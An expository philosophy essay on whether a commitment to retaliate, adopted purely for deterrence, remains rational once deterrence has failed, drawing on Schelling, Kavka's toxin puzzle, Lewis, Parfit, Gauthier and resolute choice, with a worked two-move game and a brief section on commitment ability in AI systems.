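# Do commitments adopted only to deter survive once deterrence has failed?

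## Background: the choice an agent faces after its threat has failed

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to respond to it with harm. A threat is credible when the other side believes that the threatener would carry it out. Many threats are credible because carrying them out would be in the threatener's interest anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished these from threats of acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, such as massive retaliation against a small encroachment, ramming a car that does not give way, or a costly strike over a few cents in the wage rate. Carrying out such a threat only adds to the damage. But the threatener may still have good reason to commit itself to doing so, because if the other side believes the commitment, the threatener may never have to act on it.

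A deterrent commitment is a settled readiness to retaliate that an agent adopts in order to prevent an attack. Sometimes the attack happens anyway. Retaliating can no longer prevent it, so only the drawbacks of retaliating remain. The question is whether a capable agent that adopted the commitment purely for its deterrent value would still hold it after thinking again at this point. A commitment survives reflection if the agent keeps it while reconsidering with full information and the power to drop it.

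### A game with two moves

An attacker decides whether to attack a defender. If it attacks, the defender sees this and decides whether to retaliate. The game then ends, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −50 | +10 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −60 | −40 |

The numbers stand for everything the two parties care about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says they must in any such model. If the defender minds killing bystanders, or takes some satisfaction in retaliating, the −60 already includes that.

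Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last choice and working towards the first. The defender chooses last. After an attack, it gets −50 if it does nothing and −60 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. The attacker can predict this, so it expects +10 from attacking and 0 from staying away. It therefore attacks, and the defender ends up with −50.

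In another pair of strategies, the defender plans to retaliate if attacked, and the attacker, expecting this, stays away. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker would go from 0 to −40, and the defender already has its best outcome. The pair meets this standard game-theory test of stability only because no attack occurs, so the defender never has to carry out its ruinous plan.

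Subgame perfection is a stricter requirement that closes this gap. A subgame consists of one choice in a game and everything that could follow from it. A strategy is subgame perfect if it is best for the player from the start of every subgame, including those the players do not expect to reach. The plan to retaliate fails this requirement because, after an attack, it gives the defender −60 when −50 is available. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the requirement. Karl-Göran Mäler, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, said its purpose was to exclude "empty" threats, which a player would have no interest in carrying out when the time came. Schelling influenced this work. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Selten had noted in 1964 that the game theory of the day assumed away a problem Schelling had raised,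 which was how people commit themselves to threats.

Philosophers have found a difficulty with backward induction in longer games. A player deep in the game may have to predict rational play from an opponent whose earlier moves only make sense if that opponent is not rational. This problem does not arise in the two-move game, because a defender that has just been attacked only has to choose between payoffs of −50 and −60 and does not need to predict the attacker's behavior.

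Suppose the defender has a commitment to retaliate, and the attacker's knowledge of it reduces the chance of an attack to 2%. Some chance remains because an attacker can misread the situation or do something it didn't intend, which Selten described as a trembling hand. The defender's expected payoff is then 2% of −60, or −1.2, compared with −50 without the commitment. The commitment is therefore worth 48.8 to the defender, and it would be worth having as long as the chance of an attack stayed below five in six. But if an attack does happen, a defender that keeps its commitment ends up 10 worse off than one that abandons it.

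### Why having fewer options can help

Schelling proposed making an empty threat credible by removing the defender's option not to retaliate. The attacker would then get 0 for staying away and −40 for attacking, so it would stay away. Not retaliating is the better of the defender's two options after an attack, yet removing it raises the defender's payoff from −50 to 0. An agent facing no other player could never gain this way, since it could always leave an unwanted option unused. The defender gains because the attacker responds to what the defender is able to do. Schelling expressed this as a paradox, writing that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

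The same essay illustrates this mechanism and its weakness with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price plus the forfeit would now exceed what the house is worth to the buyer, so a seller who understands this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller can't see the bet, the buyer has limited their own options and gained nothing. The seller may also be able to undo the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

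A threat can deter even if carrying it out would hurt the defender more than the attacker, as Schelling remarked and as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) also argues in *National Security Strategy*. An attacker weighs the harm it would suffer, and how likely that harm is, against its own gain. In the example, retaliation takes 50 from the attacker and 10 from the defender. With these payoffs, the attacker does better to stay away whenever it puts the chance of retaliation above one in five, however much retaliating would hurt the defender.

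### What makes the case hard

Most real threats are easier to understand than this one, because something in the situation gives the defender a reason to retaliate or makes a real commitment unnecessary. The example has to exclude these features. The two parties meet only once and nobody else is watching, so the defender has no reputation at stake. The attacker would see through a bluff. Retaliating brings the defender no other benefit. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, gave a similar list of exclusions and insisted that describing a case without the paradox does not solve it.

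Concern for its reputation can give a defender reason to retaliate. If giving in today invited later attacks with an expected loss of 15, doing nothing would be worth −65 and retaliating −60, so the defender would retaliate out of self-interest. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it expects further claims and must protect its reputation. But repetition does not always suffice. Suppose a defender faces twenty attackers in turn and everyone knows that the twentieth is the last. The defender gives in to the last because it has no reputation left to protect. Standing firm against the nineteenth would therefore gain it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier attacker, back to the first. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, set out this result and found its conflict with plausible behaviour "disturbing".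 The argument requires a known last encounter, which real rivals seldom have.

If a bluff would work, the defender should bluff. A bluff that deterred as well as a real commitment would have an expected value of −1.0 (2% of −50), slightly better than the real commitment's −1.2. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka wrote that a bluff is likely to fail when the defender is a poor liar, is a group that must decide collectively, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. A government may also fear leaks and spies. Kavka thought that bluffing was usually promising and that bluffs would therefore be likely to fail in few actual cases, though he added that writers on nuclear strategy often claim the opposite about nuclear deterrence.

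A defender might also deter an attack by leaving the attacker unsure whether it would retaliate. An attacker that put the chance of retaliation at one in four would stay away, and the defender could perhaps create that much doubt without having decided what it would do. Lewis counted this among the ways of avoiding the paradox, along with fear of uncontrolled rage and machinery that makes retaliation automatic. In the hard case, none of these is available, and only a real readiness to retaliate will deter the attacker.

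Finally, the case assumes that retaliation has no further use. If striking back destroyed weapons the attacker was about to use in a second attack, and this saved the defender more than 10, the defender would be defending itself. Lewis noted that even an apparent benefit at the time would remove the puzzle. An agent that expects to believe, after an attack, that retaliation might do some good can easily expect to retaliate.

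### Forming, carrying out and removing a commitment

Asking whether a deterrent commitment is "rational" can confuse three questions: whether the agent can form the commitment, whether it would carry out the commitment after an attack, and whether it would remove the commitment before any attack if it could.

Forming the intention to retaliate may be harder than it looks. An agent can see that it would be better off with the intention and can pledge to itself that it will retaliate. In Kavka's view this amounts to trying to form the intention, and a rational agent cannot succeed if it knows it will have conclusive reasons against the act. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) later raised the same doubt with a billionaire who pays a million dollars for merely intending to drink something that causes a day's illness. If Kavka is right about an agent, that agent never has to decide whether to carry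 out the commitment, because it cannot form the intention in the first place.

Training, habit or a fierce temper can give an agent a disposition to retaliate, a standing tendency to strike back when attacked, whether or not it could have reasoned itself into one. Once an attack has happened, backward induction implies that an agent that chooses afresh at every point, by comparing the future consequences of its options, would not retaliate. But an agent with the disposition might strike back before comparing anything, and some philosophers think that a rational agent may follow its earlier plan without reconsidering it. So neither the good reasons for adopting a commitment nor the uselessness of retaliating settles by itself what the agent will do later.

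Suppose that, before any attack, the defender can rewrite its own dispositions and considers deleting its commitment to retaliate. If the attacker would notice, deletion returns the defender's expected payoff to −50, so the defender has good reason to keep the commitment, even if it fully agrees that retaliating would be senseless. If the attacker would not notice, deletion improves the expected payoff from −1.2 to −1.0, but a defender that can delete its commitment unnoticed can bluff, so this is no longer the hard case.

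An agent could therefore endorse its commitment until the attack and still drop it afterward. There is usually some time between the attack and the retaliation, and a defender that can revise itself can use that time to remove the commitment. Removing it at that point loses no deterrence and saves 10. An attacker that foresees this will attack even if the defender has long left the commitment in place. The commitment deters such an attacker only if it will hold during that time.

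### Means, ends and capability

A thing has instrumental value for an agent when the agent wants it as a means to something else, and terminal value when the agent wants it for its own sake. Someone who takes a bitter medicine usually values it only instrumentally, and stops taking it once the illness is over.

An agent ordinarily intends an act because it wants the act, either for its own sake or for its results. Kavka pointed out that deterrent intentions are different. The defender wants to have the intention as a means of preventing the attack, and may have "no desire at all" to retaliate. The commitment has instrumental value, 48.8 in the example, only until the attack takes place, and the act of retaliating has none at any point.

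If a vengeful defender valued striking back for its own sake at 15, retaliation would be worth −45 to it and doing nothing −50. It would retaliate without needing a commitment, and a well-informed attacker would leave it alone. But changing the payoffs makes this a different game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that anyone who solves a game by quietly altering the payoffs has changed the subject. Myerson gives a related reason why economists are cautious about assuming that preferences change as needed, which is that the same assumption would let one "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. A defender that starts without a taste for revenge would have to acquire one and keep it.

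A more capable agent should manage this better in some respects. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty, and they expect people to have incentives to build AI systems that can do this. For example, a system could commit to erasing any private information it receives, whereas people cannot forget at will. Another agent could also, in principle, read a system's code and see what it will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* includes such mutually transparent designs among the classical approaches it considers. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use", because a system that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and can bind itself by mistake.

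Capability also helps an agent escape a commitment. The access that lets it install a commitment may also let it remove one, and an attacker able to read its code could see that. Schelling thought that a sophisticated negotiator might find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. He also described how negotiators reinterpret a commitment they have sworn to keep until a concession seems consistent with it, and how an opponent may help by supplying the argument. After an attack, the attacker has a strong motive to supply one, because if the defender accepts a reading of its commitment that doesn't require retaliation, the defender avoids losing 10 and the attacker avoids losing 50.

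## The view that it is rational to make the commitment and irrational to keep it

Gregory Kavka, David Lewis and Derek Parfit would broadly agree that a defender whose threat has just failed had good reason to adopt the commitment, if it was able to, but has no good reason to carry it out now. They devote much of their writing on the subject to arguing that these two judgments are consistent, though they can seem contradictory.

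### The special deterrent situation

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka called the hard case a "special deterrent situation". An agent is in one when it correctly believes that (1) it probably can't prevent a very harmful offence without really intending to retaliate, (2) the intention would very probably work, (3) the stakes are large, and the expected harms and benefits clearly favour having the intention, and (4) if the offence happened anyway, it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate.

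Kavka first put the last condition in terms of moral reasons, because he was mainly asking whether a good person may intend something terrible. For the question about rationality, he added that the defender has no interest in revenge for its own sake and knows that, once the offence has happened, its reasons against retaliating will outweigh its reasons for it. Without this stipulation, there may be nothing irrational to explain, because a vengeful defender can retaliate rationally, however wicked the retaliation is. Kavka noticed that nuclear strategists worried about whether it was rational to retaliate after a limited attack, since that would invite a second one, but seemed to see no such problem after an all-out attack. He took them to be assuming that it is irrational to bring destruction on one's own country but not on other countries.

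The defender in the two-move game meets all of these conditions. Its reasons for having the intention and its reasons against acting on it come from different effects. Kavka called the effects that an intention has whether or not the agent acts on it "autonomous effects". In the example, the commitment's value of 48.8 is an autonomous effect worth 49, from making an attack less likely, minus an expected loss of 0.2 from the risk of having to carry out the intention.

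Most intentions are useful only because they lead to the intended act. Someone who intends to catch a train, for example, usually benefits only by catching it. Kavka called an intention "problematic" when carrying it out would do harm but having it does enough good to outweigh that harm. Deterrent intentions are one kind, and he invented another that involves no enemy.

### The toxin puzzle

A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust will check whether you have the intention, and if you have it, the money arrives in the morning. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

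You can't get the million by planning to leave the toxin alone, because if that is still your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will show this. So you resign yourself to drinking, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But drinking can't be what earns the money, because by ten in the morning the million will be in your account or it won't, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. Nor can you intend to drink tonight and reconsider tomorrow, since someone who already plans to reconsider doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and at most intends to intend it.

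You could give yourself a separate reason to drink. For example, you could sign a contract that, if you don't drink, hands all your money to your least favourite political party, or hire someone to kill you in that case. Either would work, but Kavka's billionaire rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. You look for evidence that earlier winners were the people who went on to drink, and find none. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and keep muttering that you will drink the toxin.

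In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the million dollars is oddly hard to get, since drinking the toxin is easy and you would gladly do it for the money. A chapter in *Rational Commitment and Social Justice* (1998), a volume of essays for Kavka, compares this with an offer that pays for drinking the toxin, where the million would be easier to get. The difficulty arises only when the payment depends on the intention to drink and not at all on drinking.

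Kavka explained this by arguing that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. You have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If an intention were instead a command that people give themselves, you could issue the command at midnight and collect the money. He thought people's reasons for acting constrain what they can intend, just as their evidence constrains what they can believe.

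The puzzle removes most of the features of deterrence that might explain the problem. No innocent people die, nobody is angry, and there is no attacker to outguess. Yet there can still be good reason to form an intention without good reason to carry it out. The puzzle also differs from deterrence in that the person offered the million knows the afternoon will come, whereas a defender forms an intention about a situation that it hopes, and usually expects, never to face.

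### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

Kavka stated two conclusions about rationality, which he labelled R2 and R3. According to R2, in some special deterrent situations it would be rational to form the intention to retaliate, and some agents can form it, but fully rational agents cannot. According to R3, in some of these situations it would be rational for a rational agent to try to make itself less rational.

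Kavka argued for R2 on the ground that a fully rational agent's intentions follow its own view of its reasons, which here count against retaliating. He allowed that a few exceptional people might be able to give themselves a disposition to retaliate just by pledging. But such a disposition would conflict with the agent's own judgement of what it had most reason to do, so it would not be a rational intention, however useful it was. Having the disposition serves the agent's aims but acting on it defeats them, and Kavka replied to anyone who pointed out its usefulness that they had described the paradox without removing it.

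R3 follows because an agent that can't simply decide to have the intention can still acquire it indirectly, by exposing itself to influences that it expects to distort its reasoning or values. Kavka called this self-corruption in the moral version of the problem. So a rational agent can end up with the intention, though by then it is no longer fully rational.

The philosopher Frederick Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, rejected R2 while accepting that retaliation would be irrational. He pointed out that being rational is a disposition, like being fragile. A glass is still fragile if a chemist can describe freak conditions in which it wouldn't shatter, and a person can be fully rational now although Alzheimer's disease would take that away. An agent may even leave such a weakness in place on purpose. Kroon imagined a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic, and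 disastrously so for her enemies, if they did a certain thing to her. They know this and leave her alone. She could have the condition treated but chooses not to, which seems sensible.

Smith doesn't intend her psychotic behaviour, though, so Kroon needed something closer to an intention, and he found it in anger. The defender becomes angry when it imagines being attacked despite all it has done to show how much it cares about preventing an attack. Within the imagined scene, it decides to hit back, although it knows that this would be irrational. Because the anger comes from things the defender really cares about, it hasn't had to turn itself into a different sort of agent. Its opponents know that even rational people are susceptible to anger. If they attack, they are betting that the defender will stay calm, which Kroon thought unwise.

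Kroon has a good case that a capacity for anger doesn't make someone irrational, but it is less clear that he showed a rational agent can intend to retaliate. He offered a fallback on which the angry state amounts to a serious threat without being a rational intention. His solution also needs a defender with a temper, and Lewis had already counted the fear of uncontrolled rage among the ways deterrence can work without paradox. Kroon disagreed with Kavka about who can form the intention, but he agreed that a truly rational agent would choose not to retaliate after an attack. He thought an agent that did retaliate would have been unlucky, because it would have lost its claim to full rationality while an identical agent whose threat had worked kept it.

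### Judging the intention and the retaliation separately

Lewis spent less time on whether the defender can form the intention than on whether it can be rational to form it and irrational to carry it out. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that it can't, because anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Gauthier held at the time that if the policy is rational, the retaliation is too.

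In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis answered that his judgements were consistent because they were about different acts. The defender should form the intention to retaliate, but should not retaliate if deterrence fails. Gauthier had explained that to call an act irrational is to say that the agent should not perform it, and Lewis replied that he was using the word in this sense. He admitted that there was something sad about the case, since forming the intention may cause the defender to retaliate when it shouldn't.

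Parfit later strengthened this reply in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) by questioning whether the policy requires the retaliation. The policy needs only the intention or disposition to retaliate, and if it succeeds, no retaliation takes place. Any acts that result are unwelcome side-effects. Similarly, someone who rightly chooses a medical treatment with a bad side-effect can agree that things should be such that the side-effect occurs, but has no reason to welcome it and would avoid it if they could keep the benefit. After a threat has failed, the defender can avoid retaliating at no loss.

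Lewis himself raised a better objection in a footnote. An intention seems to be made up of beliefs and desires about one's own future acts, so just saying "I shall" to oneself doesn't create one. To implant an intention to retaliate, the defender would have to implant a desire that would move it to retaliate. Retaliating would then be a rational means to something the defender wanted, so it would be rational to keep the commitment as well as to make it.

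His answer was that a desire can fail to fit with the rest of what an agent wants. Acting on such a desire is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that desire without serving the whole set. This answer works well for an isolated urge. Suppose the defender feels a strong pull to strike back, but everything else it cares about counts against doing so, and retaliation comes out 10 worse overall, even counting the urge. Retaliation is then a mistake by the defender's own standards. The answer would work less well if the new desire came to fit with the others, because the payoffs would then have changed and the defender would no longer be in the hard case.

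### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit named his best-known case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), after Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a parent's children unless the parent unlocks a safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce the risk of being caught. The parent takes a drug that causes a short period of madness. Threatening the parent is now pointless, because the parent won't respond sensibly. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone, since he can't complete the crime and the parent is in no state to call the police.

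Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence the parent acts irrationally, beating the children out of love for them and burning manuscripts out of a wish to preserve them. Parfit called this rational irrationality. Gauthier objected that the crazy acts were useful because they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. In the later article, Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber watches the parent take the drug and already knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now does nothing but destroy them. If a useful disposition made every act it produced rational, this act would be rational too, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

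The drugged parent is a rather poor model of a defender reconsidering after an attack, because the parent can't think clearly about anything. The coconut case in the same article is a closer model. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide anything from the other. One has a bomb and, to enslave the other, has become disposed to carry out his threats whatever the cost. The second has protected himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats whatever the cost. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the second man will soon be free if he hands it over, but he will die if he refuses.

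He can see all of this. Parfit argued that it would now be rational for him to try to lose his disposition, and irrational to act on it. If the disposition is so strong that he can't give up the coconut, that might excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it wouldn't make his refusal rational. He is ignoring a threat, while a defender in the hard case has to carry one out, but Parfit took the same view of both. Gauthier had defended a deterrer who retaliates after her threat fails, arguing that the policy's expected value had depended on her willingness to retaliate. Parfit accepted that this may have been true, but asked, "But why should she remain faithful now?"

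### What the defender and its opponent can foresee

On this view, an agent who adopted a commitment purely to deter would give it up on reflection. Kavka wrote that a deterrer whose deterrence had failed would choose not to retaliate "if she somehow regained full rationality after the commission of the offense". An agent whose judgement stays impaired can keep the commitment, but she isn't reconsidering it properly.

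The view is hard to test by watching what people do, because it is a claim about what an agent has reason to do. It predicts behaviour only if we also assume that the agent acts on its reasons. If somebody retaliates after a threat has failed, even though doing so leaves them much worse off, Kavka or Parfit can say that the person was irrational, or that the person wanted revenge and so was never in the hard case.

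A clear-sighted attacker can also predict that a fully rational defender won't retaliate, and so will attack. A defender can avoid this only by changing itself in a way that lasts until it is time to retaliate. Parfit's parent needs the drug to work only until the robber leaves, but a robber with enough time could wait for it to wear off.

The defender's irrationality need not be certain to last. In the example, any chance of retaliation above one in five deters the attacker, so a defender with a 30% chance of staying irrational long enough to strike back would still deter it, if the attacker knew the figure. After an attack, that defender could expect −53, compared with −60 if it were certain to retaliate. So a defender might do best to make itself somewhat irrational and leave itself a good chance of recovery. But the hard case excludes deterrence by uncertainty. If the attacker will give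 way only to near-certain retaliation, the defender has to stay irrational. That may be difficult for a very capable agent, which is more likely to notice that its judgement is impaired and to know how to repair it.

### Being worse off for being rational

Two defenders with the same aims face the same attacker. The first is fully rational and cannot change itself, and it gets −50. The second has a stubborn readiness to strike back, which the attacker can see, and its expected payoff is −1.2. The difference was foreseeable. If rationality is supposed to help an agent achieve its aims, it seems strange to call the first defender the rational one.

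Replying to Gauthier, Parfit defended the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for itself. Acquiring a useful disposition is such an act, so the first defender should become like the second if it can. Gauthier would have agreed. Parfit thought they disagreed only about whether the retaliation would also be rational. In his view, an agent that can't change itself is unfortunate, but its misfortune doesn't show that the theory is wrong. He compared this to a case in which a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. They would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

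The comparison is somewhat unfair to the critic. The demon rewards a belief itself, whereas an attacker need only care whether the defender would strike back, not how it reasons or what it thinks rationality is. The fully rational defender does badly because of what its reasoning would lead it to do, and that looks more like a fault in the reasoning than missing out on the demon's reward does.

Decision theorists have argued over the same complaint in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause, favours taking both boxes, because the prediction has already been made and the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. But people who take both predictably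 end up with less money than people who take only the closed box, and critics see this as a reason to doubt that taking both is rational.

Lewis favored causal decision theory, but in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) he found that its defenders can't make the same complaint against their main rivals, who judge an act by how good it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces a large reward for whichever choice these rivals consider irrational. Learning that one will make that choice is now good news, so the choice becomes rational by their standard. A predictor can therefore openly reward choices that are irrational by Lewis's theory, but not choices that are irrational by theirs. This asymmetry is awkward, but it doesn't show which theory is correct. *Richness and rationality* defends Lewis's view that the complaint leaves the dispute unresolved.

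Others have tried to remove the handicap by changing how the agent decides. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a traveller stranded in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if he expects to be paid in town. An agent that considers only what paying would cause won't pay once it is in town. The driver can tell, and leaves it in the desert unless it can bind itself to pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory assumes that an accurate predictor can already see how it decides, and makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to. It therefore pays without having to bind itself. The same reasoning seems to favour retaliation after a failed threat, but the traveller in town has received the rescue that the payment was for, while the defender would be keeping a commitment that has just failed to protect it.

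Kavka accepted that in a world with enough special deterrent situations, the most rational agents would probably not do best. "We may regret this," he wrote, but he thought that redefining rationality would not help. This handicap gives a defender a strong reason to change itself before any attack but no reason to retaliate after one, because retaliating then recovers none of the 48.8 that the commitment was worth. To show that the retaliation is rational, a critic would have to explain how the value of adopting a policy can justify an act that the policy calls for after it has failed.

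## The view that a rational plan makes the retaliation rational

Gauthier tried to give this explanation in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He accepted that retaliating after an attack makes things worse by the defender's own values, and that the defender may still have excellent reason to form the intention to retaliate. But he thought that an intention and the act it leads to are either both rational or both irrational. So if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to act on it, even when doing nothing would leave the defender better off.

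Kavka set out the dispute as three statements that cannot all be true:

- Retaliating after the attack would be irrational.
- Forming the intention to retaliate is rational.
- If an act would be irrational in some situation, it is irrational to form the intention to do it in that situation.

Kavka and Lewis reject the last statement's link between intention and act. Before Gauthier, theorists usually kept the link and concluded that intending to retaliate is irrational because retaliating is. Gauthier also kept the link but reasoned in the opposite direction. Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* quotes a conference draft in which Gauthier described himself as "moving from the rationality of intention to the rationality of action".

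The standard theory judges each act by how well the agent can expect it to serve the agent's ends. Gauthier applied that test to intentions instead. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2013) states the theory in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, an intention is rational if adopting it maximises expected utility, and an act is rational if intending it maximised expected utility. In the two-move game, intending to retaliate maximises expected utility, so by Gauthier's rule it is rational to retaliate even if the 2% chance comes up.

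The rule lets the defender drop an intention that was never worth having. If the defender learns after the attack that its opponent would have attacked whatever threats it heard, it may drop its intention to retaliate. But if the defender was right about the 2% and was simply unlucky, it should retaliate.

### Gauthier's arguments and Kavka's replies

Kavka found four arguments in Gauthier for the rationality of retaliating. One is that if retaliation were irrational, rational agents could not form the intention to retaliate, even though they have every reason to form it. Gauthier concluded that retaliation must be rational. Kavka answered that rational agents could still acquire the intention by making themselves less rational. He added that if Gauthier's theory was wrong but often persuasive, reading Gauthier might be enough to do this. Parfit doubted that even this would be easy, because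 it is hard to make oneself believe something merely because the belief would be useful.

Gauthier seems here to infer that something is true because its being true would be helpful. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, considered a more charitable reading. Usefulness is no evidence about most matters, but it may be evidence about what is rational, because both sides take rationality to be a matter of serving one's ends. MacIntosh thought the argument failed anyway, because the intention has to make retaliation likely in order to deter, but doesn't have to make it rational. Gauthier can still say that an agent who stays rational, free and well informed will retaliate only if retaliating is rational. Kavka would agree, and would conclude that such an agent cannot deter anyone in the hard case.

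Gauthier also complained that his critics could not give a unified assessment of the agent, since they call the same person rational for forming the intention and irrational for acting on it. Kavka saw nothing incoherent in this, because people are often rational at one time and irrational at another. This case is unusual only in that the agent has chosen, for good reasons, to become less rational later.

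Another argument was that a rational agent examines larger stretches of its activity, and so judges an act by the plan it belongs to. Kavka accepted that following plans has general advantages, such as saving time on decisions and making cooperation easier. But he thought rational people were also prepared to change a plan when the stakes were high and they had relevant new information. After an attack, the defender knows it can no longer get the benefit it hoped for. Gauthier replied that the defender allowed for a possible attack when it made the plan, so it has learned only that a case it had already considered has occurred. The main question Mark Vorobej later raised was whether this is a good reason not to reconsider the plan.

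Finally, Gauthier argued that agents who consider retaliation rational are better able to achieve their ends. Kavka granted that they might be, but denied that this made retaliation rational. He asked readers to think of any trait that they agree is irrational but that doesn't ruin the lives of those who have it. If an eccentric billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with this trait and nobody else, it could be rational to try to acquire it. The trait would still be irrational, and so would the acts that came from it.

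Kavka's billionaire example refutes the general claim that any trait that benefits its holder is rational. It is less clear that the example refutes Gauthier's claim about deterrence, because it starts from a trait that everyone already agrees is irrational, and Gauthier denies that a readiness to retaliate is such a trait.

Parfit reported a more formal objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had originally argued that the standard theory itself recommends replacing it with his. Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation is worthless. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answered a dilemma of this kind by pointing out that the two theories make the same recommendations about choices in a fixed environment, where nobody else is responding to the agent.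 Dean added that an agent could choose its general policy in such an environment. The standard theory might therefore be right about which policy to choose and wrong about what to do afterwards. Dean accepted that this left the broader problem of showing why it counts against a theory that people who follow it do worse.

Kavka relied most on the toxin puzzle, because Gauthier's principle implies that a person who already has the million dollars should drink the toxin. He also suspected that Gauthier's conclusion seemed plausible partly because people are used to threats they may have to repeat, such as the threat of criminal punishment.

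### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen also defended acting on earlier plans, but his subject was how people should choose over time. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he recalls arguing in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that the standard theory leaves out rational people's ability to coordinate with their future selves and let themselves "be guided by plans that they have deliberately adopted".

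Agents can handle their plans in different ways. A myopic agent adopts whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether it will still want to follow the plan later. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and adopts only plans that it expects to carry out. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even where a fresh choice would favour something else. If the attacker can tell which kind of defender it faces, they do as follows in the two-move game:

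| Way of choosing | Plan before an attack | Act after an attack | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Retaliate | Do nothing | −50 |
| Sophisticated | Do nothing | Do nothing | −50 |
| Resolute | Retaliate | Retaliate | −1.2 |

The myopic defender sincerely plans to retaliate, but the attacker can see that the plan won't last. The sophisticated defender foresees that it would abandon such a plan, so it would give up as much as 48.8 for a device that forced it to retaliate. A resolute defender gets the same protection without a device.

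This comparison assumes that the resolute defender really will retaliate. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations made sense only if some earlier commitment ensured that the defender would carry out its threat. A supporter of resolute choice can answer that resoluteness does ensure it. People do sometimes stick to plans they would now rather drop, such as getting up at the hour they chose the night before. But getting up usually still does them some good, whereas retaliating does the defender none.

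The main objection to resolute choice is that it makes what someone should do now depend on what they planned earlier. If two defenders have just suffered identical attacks and only one had planned to retaliate, the standard theory implies that both should do the same thing, because they can bring about the same outcomes from now on. Resolute choice implies that only the one who had planned to retaliate should do so, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

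McClennen's supporters can reply that the first defender is partway through a plan rather than starting afresh, and that the plan could protect it only because it was an agent that carries out its plans. This is a good reason to become resolute before an attack, but it is less clear how it gives the defender a reason to retaliate after one.

The idea of coordinating with a future self also fits deterrence rather badly. People usually coordinate because everyone involved gains. Of a hundred resolute defenders, about 98 would avoid an attack and finish 50 better off than as sophisticated choosers. The other two would be attacked, retaliate and finish 10 worse off. Only those two have to decide whether to carry out the plan, and they have gained nothing from it.

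Recent work on dynamic choice considers some cases where resoluteness is easier to defend. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) discusses how a person's unrestrained choices can add up to a result that is bad by their own standards. Someone might put off saving for retirement every month, for example, because one month makes so little difference. Resolve would help this person get something they still want and can still have. By contrast, a defender whose threat has failed has one decision to make, and sticking to the plan cannot get it anything it wants.

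Another difficulty is that a resolute defender in the hard case retaliates even though it still prefers to do nothing. MacIntosh calls such acts "counterpreferential" and asks why anyone would perform them. The best available answer seems to be that the defender's values once favoured the plan, so retaliation expresses those values indirectly.

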